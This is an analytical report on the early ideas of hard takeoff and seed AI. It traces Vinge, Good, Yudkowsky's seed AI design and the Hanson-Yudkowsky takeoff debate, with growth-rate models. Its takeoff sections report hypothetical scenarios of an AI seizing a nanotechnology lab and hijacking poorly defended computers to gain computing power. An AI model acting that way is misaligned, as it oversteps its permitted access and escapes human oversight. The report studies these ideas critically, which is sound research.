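# Hard takeoff and seed AI: a claim about speed and a claim about design

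## The two claims, and what it would mean for one to require the other

Early writing on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence includes a claim about speed, called hard takeoff, and a claim about design, called seed AI. A takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, and a hard takeoff is one that lasts hours to weeks. A seed AI is a program that understands its own source code (the instructions its programmers wrote) and architecture, and whose makers intend it to redesign both repeatedly. Early writers often combined the two claims in a single story in which programmers write a small program, the program rewrites itself into a slightly better one, the better one does the same, and within days the result is far beyond human ability.

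Neither definition links design to speed, so treating evidence about one claim as evidence about the other requires a separate argument for that link. Someone would need such an argument to conclude that any takeoff will be slow because current AI systems do not rewrite themselves in this way, or that a self-rewriting program must be coming because they expect a fast takeoff.

### A claim about speed

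The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (2005), in a talk for that year's Accelerating Change conference, asked how long the transition through the "Singularity" would take. He used the word to mean the development of creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans. In a soft takeoff, he proposed, the transition takes years, and people may not agree on when it began and ended. In a hard takeoff, it takes "perhaps less than 100 hours" and comes "without obvious precursors".

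Vinge's example of a hard takeoff was Greg Bear's "Blood Music", a 1983 story that Bear later expanded into a novel. A biotechnologist makes simple computers out of his own white blood cells. When his employer orders him to destroy them, he injects them into his body to smuggle them out. The cells multiply, evolve, become self-aware and begin to remake him, and then other people. They alter their own genetic material, but nobody wrote them as a program that would study and improve its own source code. Vinge also imagined a hard takeoff as the side effect of an innocent experiment, as a marketing coup and as the climax of an arms race, all of which are circumstances rather than designs. The story is good evidence of what Vinge wanted the term to cover, though not that such a thing could happen.

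His definition combines short duration with lack of warning, but either can occur without the other. Suppose AI ability rose for ten years along a steepening curve that forecasters had predicted, then went from human level to far beyond it in eighty hours. That takeoff would be very short, but everyone would have had warning. If instead a laboratory reached human-level AI when nobody expected it, then needed five years to get much further, the takeoff would be soft despite the lack of warning.

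Later usage does not consistently separate the two. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, defines a hard takeoff as both quick and sudden, though it also allows that a continuous takeoff can eventually become very fast. LessWrong, a forum with its own reference entries, gives a duration of "minutes, days, or months" and describes the rise as abrupt and local, meaning that it happens in one place and not across the whole economy. An essay on the same forum, *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, recommends "hard" and "soft", or "sharp" and "smooth", to describe the curve's shape. It objects to calling smooth takeoffs "slow", because a smooth takeoff may well finish at an earlier date, since AI would contribute to AI development from early on.

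Other writers classified takeoffs by duration alone, as Nick Bostrom later did. That convention is more useful here, because a question about speed becomes very difficult to answer if "hard" also means unexpected or confined to one laboratory. In this report, a hard takeoff lasts hours to weeks, a soft one lasts years or longer, and one that lasts months is neither.

### A claim about design

The term "seed AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. In *Re: AI*, a post to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1999) took credit for inventing the term and defined a seed AI as an AI that "understands its own source code" and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture. He wrote that the AI would redesign itself to be more intelligent, use the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it either reached the limits of the available hardware or became intelligent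 enough to create nanotechnology, with which it could quickly build its own infrastructure.

This definition doesn't specify a length of time. Both stopping points are levels of hardware or ability, and a program could reach them in an afternoon or in forty years and still fit the definition. The LessWrong entry for seed AI adds to Yudkowsky's definition the condition that the rewriting goes on without human intervention, but it doesn't specify a speed either.

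Yudkowsky (2001), *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defines the two terms separately. Its glossary defines hard takeoff by its duration ("days or hours") and seed AI by what its makers design it to do. A table of assumptions in the same work also lists rapid, self-directed changes of architecture in one row and a hard takeoff of "weeks or hours" in another. In the body of the text, however, Yudkowsky connected the two. He expected a single seed AI to become superintelligent by the quickest physically possible route, and he gave "the dynamics of recursive self-enhancement" as the reason. That is an argument from the design to the speed, and it needs its own support because the conclusion does not follow from the definitions.

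### Good's argument leaves both open

Both ideas come from a short passage in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the British statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", and there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind.

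Good's argument does not imply any particular speed, because he did not estimate how long a machine would need to design its successor or how much better the successor would be. His premises would still hold if each round of design took a decade. He forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist within the twentieth century, but this concerns the date of the explosion, not its length. He came closest to estimating the gap between a human-level machine and an ultraintelligent one when he remarked that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human attainments, doubling the cost would probably buy ultraintelligence. He used the word "gradually" for the pace of improvement when discussing a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. Good answered that the machine could improve itself out of all recognition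 "by acquiring new equipment".

New equipment is hardware, and the passage does not involve rewriting source code. In Good's main argument, the machine designs other machines. He offered "no blueprint", but he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network that people would teach much as they teach a child, by positive and negative reinforcement. Such a machine is closer to present-day AI than to a program that reads and edits itself. Good declined to guess what principles later machines would work on, since machines would design them.

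Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also read Good as describing a feedback process in technology, which need not be one program rewriting its own code. They add that a feedback loop does not by itself determine how fast AI improves. Scarce computing power, slow experiments or diminishing returns can limit the loop, so better AI may keep producing better AI without an explosion.

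### Code, weights and scaffolds

The meaning of "rewriting itself" depends on where an AI's abilities are stored. Source code is the form of a program that programmers can read and edit. For example, a thermostat's code might contain a line that switches on the heating when the room falls below 18 degrees. Anyone who understands the line can change 18 to 20 and know what will happen.

A neural network is a large formula that turns inputs into outputs, and most of its ability lies in its weights, which are numbers inside the formula. A toy network might estimate the price of a house by multiplying its floor area by one weight, multiplying its age by another and adding the results. With weights of 3,000 and −500, a house of 100 square metres that is 20 years old comes out at 290,000. The computer finds these weights in a training run, without a programmer choosing them. It starts from arbitrary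 values, compares its estimates with the real prices of several thousand houses, shifts each weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats. The code that does this may fit on a page, and the run doesn't change it. A person can see what each weight does when there are only two, but a large network has billions, and a reader would learn almost nothing from a printout of them.

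A scaffold is ordinary code around a trained model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. For example, a short program might give the model a bug report, run the code it writes and return any error message, repeating until the tests pass. A programmer, or the model itself, can make the whole system more useful by rewriting that loop, without changing any of the model's weights.

Recursive self-improvement is a broader idea than any of these. It is any process in which better AI helps to make still better AI, whether or not one program rewrites itself. Suppose a model finds a more efficient way to do the arithmetic of a training run, engineers use the saved computation to train a stronger model, and the stronger model finds a further saving. The process is recursive, even though no system in it changed its own code. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) reserves the term for gains that continue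 along a sequence of systems, each helping to produce the next, so a single lucky saving would not qualify.

Writers also use "self-improvement" for many other things. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, found the word applied to models that revise their own answers, models that train on data they generated, agents that rewrite their own code and systems that carry out AI research. Revising an answer doesn't change the AI itself. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has proposed a stricter vocabulary, which *ReSI* (2026) reports. He uses "self-modification" for any program that changes itself, whether or not the change improves it, such as a computer virus that scrambles its own code to escape a scanner. He uses "self-improvement" for a program that gets better within a fixed algorithm, as the house-price network does when it trains on more sales. He keeps "recursive self-improvement"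 for the case where each version is better than the last at optimizing the versions after it.

A seed AI that worked as Yudkowsky intended would be a case of recursive self-improvement, but most conceivable cases of recursive self-improvement would not be seed AIs.

### Three senses of "requires"

To say that hard takeoff requires seed AI could mean that the connection holds by definition, as being a widow requires having been married. Neither term requires the other in this way, because Vinge's definition of hard takeoff specifies no particular kind of program and Yudkowsky's definition of seed AI specifies no particular span of time. A writer can always connect the terms by defining them differently. For example, the takeoff entry on LessWrong describes a soft takeoff as an AI that would "self-improve over a period of years or decades", which builds a mechanism into a term for speed. Adopting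 that wording is a choice about vocabulary and provides no evidence about AI.

The connection could instead be causal. One causal claim is that only a self-rewriting program could take AI from human level to far beyond it within weeks. The converse is that a seed AI, once running, would inevitably do so. Either could be true without the other. AISafety.info denies something close to both, holding that hard takeoff does not require recursive self-improvement and that recursive self-improvement could be gradual. Seed AI is one form of recursive self-improvement, so if a hard takeoff can happen without any recursive self-improvement, it can happen without a seed AI. But if some other form is gradual, such as one with human engineers at every step, that does not show that a seed AI could be gradual too.

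A weaker causal claim is that self-rewriting makes a takeoff faster but is not necessary for a fast one. If so, a fast takeoff would not imply that the system had rewritten itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) leans toward a similar view of autonomy in general, suggesting that fully autonomous self-improvement could produce the most dramatic growth, but it describes the dynamics of such processes as poorly understood.

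Finally, one claim can be the reason for believing the other. In 2001, Yudkowsky based his claim about speed on his claim about design. If the AI that people build is not a seed AI, his argument does not apply to it. That does not make a slow takeoff more certain, but anyone who still expects a hard one needs a different argument.

### Four kinds of case

Cases with each of the four combinations of speed and design can test the causal claims. Yudkowsky's expected scenario has both speed and self-rewriting, while "Blood Music" has only speed. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, had self-rewriting without speed, since its rules could modify its rules. Yudkowsky described it as in a sense the first attempt at a seed AI, though it had no general intelligence. The path that attracted Vinge has neither feature, because people use computers to amplify their own intelligence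 and the transition takes years.

| | Hard takeoff (hours to weeks) | Slower takeoff, or none |
|---|---|---|
| **A program that rewrites itself** | Yudkowsky's seed AI scenario | Eurisko |
| **No program that rewrites itself** | "Blood Music" | Vinge's amplified human thinkers |

A sound case in the lower-left cell would show that a hard takeoff does not require a seed AI, and one in the upper-right cell would show that a seed AI need not lead to a hard takeoff. Cases in the other two cells are compatible with every view about whether one requires the other. For example, imagining many fast, self-rewriting programs would not show that their speed depended on the rewriting.

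The entries so far are weak. "Blood Music" is fiction, so it can separate two definitions but cannot establish a cause. To do that, the lower left needs a mechanism that could plausibly work. Eurisko was real, but it improved its rules largely by mutating pieces of code and discarding the ones that failed. A defender of the link between design and speed can fairly reply that this is not what Yudkowsky meant by a program that understands itself. Eurisko also never reached human level, so there was no takeoff whose speed could be measured. It shows that a program can rewrite itself without coming close to an explosion, but not how fast a program of human ability would improve by doing the same.

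## Yudkowsky's seed AI design, 1998 to 2002

Yudkowsky (1998) first set out the seed AI design in *Coding A Transhuman AI*, in response to the philosopher Max More, who had challenged the assertion that human-level AI implies AI beyond human ability. The paper tried to answer More by specifying every principle that would affect such an AI's path. Over the next four years Yudkowsky turned the design into a plan for a whole software industry, then into a longer treatment called *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, and finally into a book chapter. From 2000 he had the backing of a new nonprofit, the Singularity Institute. He wanted the AI to serve as a "Transition Guide", which, he explained in 2001, would develop nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) safely and see humanity through whatever followed.

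### The parts of the program

Programmers were to build the AI out of modules, including one for each subject. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) listed four abilities that such a module would give the AI within its subject: representing, noticing, understanding and inventing. Other modules would handle causes, similarities and goals across all subjects. A programmer who wanted the AI to analyse a company's cash flow would then need to write only the cash-flow module, because the general reasoning would already be there.

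The most important module was the one for source code. Suppose the AI examines a routine that keeps a list of customers in alphabetical order. To represent the routine, the AI needs a data structure that mirrors its steps. Small pieces of code then detect simple facts, such as that a certain loop runs once for each customer. To understand the routine, the AI connects these facts to a purpose, which is to keep the list in order so that another routine can find a name quickly. To invent, it starts from that purpose and produces a different design that serves it better.

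In the 1999 definition, "understands its own source code" meant having these four abilities. When a reader asked how anyone would make a program understand, Yudkowsky referred him to the section of the design that explained the abilities. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to be self-aware, meaning that it would have a model of itself, whether or not it had conscious experience.

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) divided an AI's understanding of code into four grades. At the lowest, the AI can speed up a program without changing its method, as an optimizing compiler does. At the second, it can recognise that two routines do the same job by different methods. At the third, it can trace some measure of its own thinking, such as how quickly it recalls a concept, to the algorithm responsible, and can test a replacement. At the highest, it has a concept of intelligence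 as the product of the whole system and can trace that concept down to particular pieces of code. He cautioned that even then, the AI's inventions might be no better than what its programmers had already written.

### From programmers to program

At first, the AI would do little of its own redesign. Under the 2000 plan, volunteers and a small paid team would write a simplified AI whose parts they could read directly, and other programmers would use it to find bugs. A new programming language, Flare, would let people and the AI attach notes to any piece of a program. Later versions would translate freely between Flare and machine instructions, so the AI could read and optimize all of its own code. In the final stage, a research team would build the full seed AI, called Elisson, and explain everything to it, from the lowest-level code to the reasons behind the design. Yudkowsky allowed about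 four years for the simplified AI to gain a substantial number of users and six more for the rest.

By April 2001 he had replaced this plan with three stages of work by a private team. In a mailing-list post that August, *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) listed what the team would have to achieve. The AI's parts would first have to work separately, and then work together to produce a single "choreographed" thought. The programmers would choose this thought in advance and debug the general machinery until it produced the thought, without writing any code specifically for it.

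The work would then continue on three tracks. For symbols, programmers would write the concept "three billiard balls" by hand. Later they would delete it and put the AI in a simulated world where the concept was useful, to see whether the AI would form it on its own. For thoughts, the AI would start with fixed patterns that had a few blanks to fill and end up combining symbols as freely as people combine words in a sentence. For deliberation, one thought would at first trigger another by prior arrangement, and eventually whole sequences would run without it. Yudkowsky guessed that an AI could learn to play tic-tac-toe once it had finished the deliberation track and was partway along the other two.

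In this first stage, the program would already modify itself much as Eurisko did, using rules that improved other rules, without deliberate thought about its design. In the second stage, the AI would apply its general intelligence to its own design and rewrite itself in machine code. People would then do less programming and more teaching. In the third stage, they would raise its skills to human level, especially its skill at design, or give it more hardware, until it surpassed them.

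The 2002 chapter describes the same handover in terms of who makes most of the improvements. At first the AI contributes no more than a compiler would. It then improves a few small components, using measures of success supplied by the programmers. Later it does a significant share of the work, although the programmers' creativity still drives progress. Eventually it makes the same kinds of improvement as they do, but fewer or worse ones. Yudkowsky ended his list there because, he said, AI researchers treated anything beyond that point as taboo. The obvious next steps were an AI that matched its programmers and then one that outdid them.

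Self-improvement was thus a late benefit of the design and "not a cheap way to achieve AI". In February 2002, Yudkowsky guessed that 80% of the effort of building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10% into making the AI improve itself and 10% into making it safe for people.

### Why people had to build it by hand

Yudkowsky did not believe that anyone could grow a mind from one simple principle. He compared intelligence to a body, in which the heart does nothing useful alone but everything else stops without it. In the 2002 chapter, he argued that neural networks and simulated evolution were popular with researchers partly because each works as a standalone tool. He was willing to use them as components, but he expected that people would have to design the system connecting them.

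He also thought that deliberate design could produce things that evolution could not. Evolution rarely finds two changes that are harmful separately but useful together. The genetic code, for example, uses 64 three-letter "words" to specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Reassigning one of the spare words to a new amino acid would disrupt proteins throughout the organism unless millions of other changes happened at once. A programmer facing a similar problem can plan all the changes and make them together. A seed AI could too, but only if it knew what each part of its code was for.

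The plan required code that the AI could understand. In ordinary software, much of the purpose of each part exists only in the programmer's head, so the plan called for programmers to record that purpose in a form the AI could use. In 2001 Yudkowsky listed "self-opaque neural nets" among the things that might keep an AI from fully rewriting its own goals. An AI could still change a part it did not understand, but only by trying changes and keeping the ones that worked.

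Yudkowsky expected a mind that could read and edit itself to have large advantages. People have no sense organ for code, so he compared a human programmer to a blind painter who also lacks a visual cortex. An AI with a module for code might therefore program better than people before it matched their general intelligence. It could also inspect its own memory and attention, which people cannot do in any detail. Above all, each improvement to its intelligence would make it better at improving itself. Human culture had also grown quickly, he wrote, but human brains had stayed much the same.

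Other advantages on his list could help any mind that ran as software, even one that could not understand its own code. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a chip can carry out billions of steps one after another. A project with an impressive result might also raise the money for hundreds of times more computing power. He calculated that a sixfold increase in computing power, matching the growth of the prefrontal cortex over five million years of human evolution, would take 3.9 years if computing power doubled every 18 months.

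### Snaps, bottlenecks and the missing clock

The day after Yudkowsky announced the design, the economist Robin Hanson asked him on the same mailing list what he based his estimates of very fast growth on, if not on comparisons with other cases in which intelligence had grown. Yudkowsky answered that a seed AI's path "consists of a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks". He argued that each gain in intelligence either makes the AI efficient enough to find the next gain or does not, so progress is either very easy or very hard, and that slow progress happens only when people intervene or add computing power.

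In an invented example, each improvement makes an average of 0.5 more possible. A hundred improvements then lead to 50 more, then 25, and the process dies out after about 200 in all. If the average is 1.5 instead, the same hundred lead to 150, then 225, and the tenth round after the start brings nearly 5,800. A modest change in the AI's ability could move it from the first situation to the second, and the shift would look like a snap.

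The numbers count rounds, however, not hours. Ten rounds take less than a day if each lasts an hour, and a decade if each lasts a year. Yudkowsky allowed for slow rounds when he wrote that the AI might be slow enough for people to watch the snap "in slow motion". His argument is a reason to expect a self-rewriting program to improve unevenly, but it doesn't show how long any part of that improvement would take.

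Even the unevenness depends on a further assumption. If each improvement made 1.02 others possible, the process would sustain itself, but an initial hundred improvements would lead to only about 122 in the tenth round. Growth would be steady and unremarkable for a long time. Yudkowsky had to assume that such middling values are rare, and he cited history as support. Existing AI programs, he wrote, either improved easily or got stuck, and both human evolution and AI research had advanced through a few breakthroughs with long pauses between them.

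Hanson read the history differently, arguing that people try the easy, valuable improvements first, which cancels out much of the benefit of becoming smarter. Most growth, in his view, comes from many small improvements spread across a whole economy. He accepted that there had been sharp transitions, but said they were far from support for "AI gods in a few weeks" because they had changed the rate of growth without producing sudden jumps in the level reached. The Cro-Magnon population, for instance, did not become a hundred times larger within a few years.

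Yudkowsky replied that none of these cases had the right structure, because in human evolution one thing improves another, whereas a seed AI improves itself. He wrote this as y′ = P(y), meaning that the AI's rate of progress depends on its current ability, y. He was right that Hanson's examples contain no mind that redesigns itself. But he left P unspecified, and the equation cannot yield a number of days until someone measures or estimates P. He offered the equation only as an analogy and said he would bet all his worldly possessions that the AI would not follow it. He based his forecast on picturing how the design would behave, and he classed the "sudden snap of optimization" as a guess.

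Yudkowsky gave clock times in other writing from the period, but he did not derive them from the design. In *The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky (1999) gave what he called a hoped-for timeline. A seed AI starts running on 8 January 2008, breaks through its last bottleneck at nine in the morning, takes control of a small nanotechnology laboratory at ten, and brings about the Singularity by two in the afternoon. He presented this as the way people ought to do it and offered no calculation for any of the times. The plan of 2000 includes an estimate of "a couple of days", with a range from hours to weeks, for an AI already far beyond human ability to develop advanced nanotechnology. The estimate does not include the time the AI would take to reach that level.

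The plan also shows how much the speed could depend on the available hardware, whose limits were one of the two stopping points in Yudkowsky's 1999 definition. He described three situations the team might face once Elisson showed promise. The computers in the institute's basement might be enough, or the team might have to rent better ones for a few days at a cost of a couple of million dollars. If no adequate computer existed anywhere, the team would continue its research and try again when a significantly better one came along, which might take years even if the program stayed the same.

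Yudkowsky also changed his definition of a hard takeoff. In June 2001 he defined it by its duration, but in the August milestones he described it as a climb that needs no significant further human help and does not stop until the AI is well past human intelligence. A ten-year climb would fit that description. He stressed that the term did not refer to the moment when an AI starts modifying its own code, though the two might coincide.

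By 2002, Yudkowsky wrote that he had "no idea how fast progress will occur" once an AI could keep improving without its programmers. He still expected it to pass through the human range without staying there long, because it would be a strange coincidence if every way of improving further ran out at exactly human level. This is a good reason to doubt that AI would stop at human level, but a weaker reason to expect it to pass through quickly, since an AI that improved steadily for twenty years would not stop there either.

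Yudkowsky's forecasts in these years are mostly about when the Singularity would arrive, not how long the takeoff would last. The 2000 plan aimed for 2010, and preferably 2005, because he wanted to finish before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology. In January 2001 he defended a date of 2008, with a range extending to 2020. A year later he gave a range of 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely.

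### What became of the design

Nobody built Yudkowsky's seed AI. In January 2001 he believed he knew how to make one run on a cluster of ordinary networked computers. When another member of the mailing list asked to see the project plan, he replied that he had not yet written the design in enough detail for engineers to start work, and that he had neither funding nor engineers. An old reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, lists the Singularity Institute among the organisations trying to build a seed AI and states that no seed AI was known to exist. An editor later marked LessWrong's *Seed AI* entry as out of date because it still described the institute as trying to build one.

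The 2002 chapter was not published in a book until 2007. By then, Yudkowsky no longer considered its theory useful for building an AI from scratch, though he thought it a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence had evolved. On his personal website, he called everything he had produced up to and including 2002 "completely obsolete".

He kept the idea of an AI that rewrites itself. The same web page describes an intelligence explosion in those terms and gives his research goal as a formal theory of how a mind could modify itself precisely, including the part that does the modifying. In 2008 he returned to the question of speed with a new argument about growth that did not depend on the modules, Flare, or Elisson.

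## The argument from self-rewriting to speed, 2008 to 2014

Yudkowsky published the new argument in a December 2008 blog post about hard takeoff, during a public debate with Hanson over whether a single AI could race ahead of the rest of the world. Part of the debate concerned brain emulations, computer simulations of particular human brains. Yudkowsky's slogan for his side was "AI go FOOM", where "foom" is a sound effect for very rapid self-improvement.

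### Closing the loop

In his exchange with Hanson a decade earlier, Yudkowsky had contrasted processes in which one thing improves another with an AI that improves itself. He now compared their growth curves. He roughly estimated that constant natural selection had improved the brains of human ancestors at a steady or rising rate, and that the knowledge those brains produced had grown exponentially or faster. He expected an AI that rewrote its own cognitive algorithms to follow a different kind of curve.

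He illustrated the difference with bonds. Suppose a bond worth 100 dollars pays 5 dollars a year. An owner who puts every payment in a drawer gains the same amount each year, which Yudkowsky wrote as y = m·t, where y is the total gain, t is time and m is the yearly payment. After 50 years, this owner has the bond and 250 dollars in the drawer. An owner who spends every payment on more bonds also earns interest on the interest. Each year's gain then depends on the owner's total wealth, so the equation becomes dy/dt = m·y, where y is now that wealth and m is the interest rate. This owner's wealth grows exponentially, reaching nearly 1,150 dollars after 50 years.

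Yudkowsky concluded that a system whose output feeds back into itself in this way should either "peter out rapidly", because improvements stop leading to further improvements, or explode. A gentle takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought far less likely in an AI than in a process whose improver stays the same. Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every year or two, had held while people did the research. He thought it would be very odd if the same curve continued once the computers did the research themselves.

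The bond example does not support this conclusion. The second owner's money compounds for 50 years and neither levels off nor explodes. Yudkowsky said he did not mean that an AI would literally follow a curve to infinity, only that its curve should differ from the present one. We need a more general equation to see what would produce an explosion and how long it would take.

### Shape and clock

One such equation is dA/dt = k·A^r. Here A is the AI's ability, measured so that A = 1 at the start, and k is its rate of improvement at that point. The growth exponent, r, determines how much a gain in ability speeds up the next gain. At r = 1, the equation describes the reinvested bonds, and every doubling takes equally long. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and A reaches infinity in a finite time, though in practice the AI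 would run into some physical limit first.

If r = 1 and k = 0.7 per year, the AI's ability doubles about once a year, so a thousandfold gain (about ten doublings) takes about ten years. If k is 0.7 per day, the same gain takes about ten days. Both AIs improve themselves, and their curves differ only in the unit on the time axis.

Time needed for a thousandfold gain, starting from A = 1:

| Growth exponent | k = 0.7 per year | k = 0.7 per day |
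|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | about 87 years | about 87 days |
| r = 1 | about 10 years | about 10 days |
| r = 2 | about 17 months | about 34 hours |

An AI with diminishing returns and a fast clock (r = 0.5, k = 0.7 per day) reaches the thousandfold mark in under three months, while one with explosive returns and a slow clock (r = 2, k = 0.7 per year) needs 17 months. Self-rewriting is a reason to expect a higher r, because better code would make the AI a better programmer. The value of k depends on other things, such as how long the AI takes to test a change.

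A defender of the link between design and speed can reply that explosive growth eventually becomes fast enough to meet any time limit. With r = 2 and k = 0.7 per year, a thousandfold takeoff lasts 17 months if the AI reaches human level at A = 1, but about five days if it reaches human level at A = 100. This supports the link, but applying it requires an estimate of where human level falls on the curve, which Yudkowsky's post does not give. One of its readers complained that machines had already outperformed people at various tasks for decades, and asked why the clock on the takeoff had not started yet.

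Yudkowsky was right that steady exponential growth would be a coincidence if r could take any value, since it requires r to be exactly 1. But a takeoff can be slow at any value of r if k is small enough.

### The human timescale

Yudkowsky also argued directly about speed. He ends his post by admitting that no mathematics could predict the course of a hard takeoff quantitatively, because real progress would include sudden jumps, bottlenecks and windfalls, and feedback would magnify them all. A reader named Phil replied that, in that case, Yudkowsky could not claim that the process might take an hour or a day but not six months.

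Yudkowsky answered with an analogy to the asteroid Apophis, which could hit Earth only if it first passed through a small region of space that astronomers call a keyhole. They can estimate the size of the keyhole without knowing exactly where the asteroid will go. Similarly, Yudkowsky thought, only a small part of the range of possible takeoff speeds would seem gradual to people. Most of the universe is likewise far too hot or too cold for people, who notice this less than they should because they live in one of the exceptions. He thought an AI would probably improve either so slowly that it seemed stuck or so fast that nobody could follow it.

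This would be a good argument if the AI's speed were drawn at random from everything that physics allows. But Phil pointed out that an AI starts out tied to the human timescale, because people do all the early work on it, perhaps for many years, and it needs them to build its parts for some time after that. Yudkowsky's own design had also relied on people for the early work. In a passage reproduced on the website *intelligence explosion*, he compared a new AI to a baby that would "almost immediately flatline" if it had to improve itself. The AI would therefore begin to improve itself at something like the pace of a human project.

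A later reader made the simplest objection, that nobody had estimated m. The compound growth equation works with any value of m, and no particular value separates fast growth from slow.

Another reader, luzr, doubted that an AI could learn enough by thinking alone, because it would have to test its ideas, and some tests need equipment on the scale of a particle accelerator. Someone replied that an AI could use the internet and control laboratory hardware. That would let it run experiments, but it would not shorten an experiment that takes a month. Luzr also suspected that most of an AI's mind would be learned rather than written, which might leave it unable to improve itself even if it could build a better successor.

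A further reply to luzr addresses whether the design matters at all. Its author saw nothing magic about the word "self", because if an AI can write a better AI, it makes no difference whether the new program counts as the same one. The author thought the main difficulty might be making sure that a program written from scratch had the same goals. If this is right, the feedback Yudkowsky described requires an AI that is good at AI research, but it need not be built to edit itself.

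### Other sources of speed

Yudkowsky based his case on self-rewriting and several other factors. He thought self-rewriting was the biggest and sharpest break with the past, but "nowhere near being the only such factor".

One was a last missing component. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA and have brains of broadly similar anatomy, yet their abilities are very different, so perhaps a mind becomes much more powerful once a final part is in place. Yudkowsky called this only a light suggestion, because the two species had been separate long enough for many changes to add up. He also noted that the decisive change might have been in motivation, such as greater curiosity, in which case AI developers should not expect a similar jump. But if a missing component does exist, human programmers could add it, and the AI would suddenly become much more capable without rewriting itself.

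Yudkowsky also considered a sudden gain in computing power. He imagined an AI on a thousand processors, improving itself so slowly that its planned changes will take another 50 years. It then finds weaknesses in ordinary software and takes over many poorly defended computers, or perhaps earns enough money to rent more. He supposed that 10,000 times more computing power might make such an AI improve ten times faster. By itself, that would shorten the 50 years to five, which is still a soft takeoff. But he argued that every later improvement would also run on 10,000 times more hardware, and so would be more likely to lead to others. The extra hardware could push the AI from slow improvement into runaway improvement, much as adding uranium to a pile can start a chain reaction.

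A third possible source of speed was hardware overhang, a stock of computing power already in place that a new AI method could use at once. Yudkowsky believed that computers had become very fast while nobody knew how to make them think. Whoever found the right method might therefore get a mind that, from its first day, thought much faster than people. The speed would come from the chips, and the method could be anything that ran on them. He added that people probably made poor use of the experimental data they already had, so a better reasoner might learn a lot without waiting for new results.

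The last was insight. Yudkowsky expected a jump when an AI came to understand AI theory as well as human researchers do. The AI would have to be able to rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook, and not just its own source code. By this test, an AI that could improve the textbook might produce the real explosion even if it used its ideas to design a different AI, while a program that edited its own code skilfully but had no new ideas about intelligence would not.

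### Hanson's many small pieces

In 2014 Hanson applied to intelligence his view that economic growth is the sum of many small improvements. Miles Brundage's *superintelligence review* quotes his remark that "intelligence" is a name for being better at many mental tasks by using many good mental modules, so "there's no one place to improve it". Hanson could not see how one project would improve its own intelligence vastly faster than everyone else combined could improve theirs.

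On this view, an AI that can edit its own code gains little from it. It needs better ways of handling images, contracts, chemistry and many other subjects. Engineers and companies elsewhere are working on all of these, and the AI can match only a small part of their output. It would do better to trade for their improvements than to reinvent them, and then it would grow about as fast as the economy around it. Hanson also asked why nobody expected an explosion from other tools that help to improve themselves. One example he gave was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who had proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve itself (mentioned in *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's 2014 notes for an online reading group).

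Yudkowsky's 2002 design was also a collection of modules, so the two mostly agreed about what a mind contains. They disagreed about how much an integrated mind could do that a group could not. In the 2008 post, Yudkowsky observed that four chimpanzees do not add up to a human, though a human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's. Similarly, a thousand scientists who have each read part of a field's literature and must explain it to one another in words are no substitute for one scientist who has read all of it and can connect any two results directly. This is a fair reason to think that enlarging one mind could be worth more than adding minds. But nobody had enlarged a mind in this way, so neither man could say how large the advantage would be.

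Hanson mainly objects to the idea that one project would leave everyone else behind, which does not imply that progress would be slow. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) credits him with forecasting that the world economy would come to double every one to twelve months. At those rates, a thousandfold expansion takes between ten months and ten years. That is too slow for a hard takeoff but far faster than present growth, and it involves a whole economy of machines and people rather than one central program.

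### Returns on reinvestment

In the 2013 report, Yudkowsky tried to turn the argument into a research problem. He called the central question "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligent an AI becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself. He defined self-improvement broadly, to include an AI or a population of AIs rewriting its own code, writing a successor or an entirely new AI, building a better chip factory, or earning money to rent more servers. He thought it foolish to adopt a definition that excluded some of the ways a machine might become powerful. With this definition, his case for an intelligence explosion no longer depended on a program that understands its own source code.

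He used the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago on 2 December 1942, to introduce the problem. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. If each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, the reaction grows. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew this slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, as the split atoms' fragments decayed, and the reaction could not grow without them. If the immediate neutrons alone had given an average of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

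Yudkowsky used the reactor to illustrate the difference between a multiplication factor below one and a factor above one, and he warned against reading it as an analogy for AI. The example also separates the two parts of the growth equation, the multiplication factor and the length of each round. The factor is the same in both reactions, but the second is 1,200 times as fast because its rounds are shorter. If Fermi had known only that each neutron led to 1.0006 others, he could not have worked out whether he had minutes or a fraction of a second to act.

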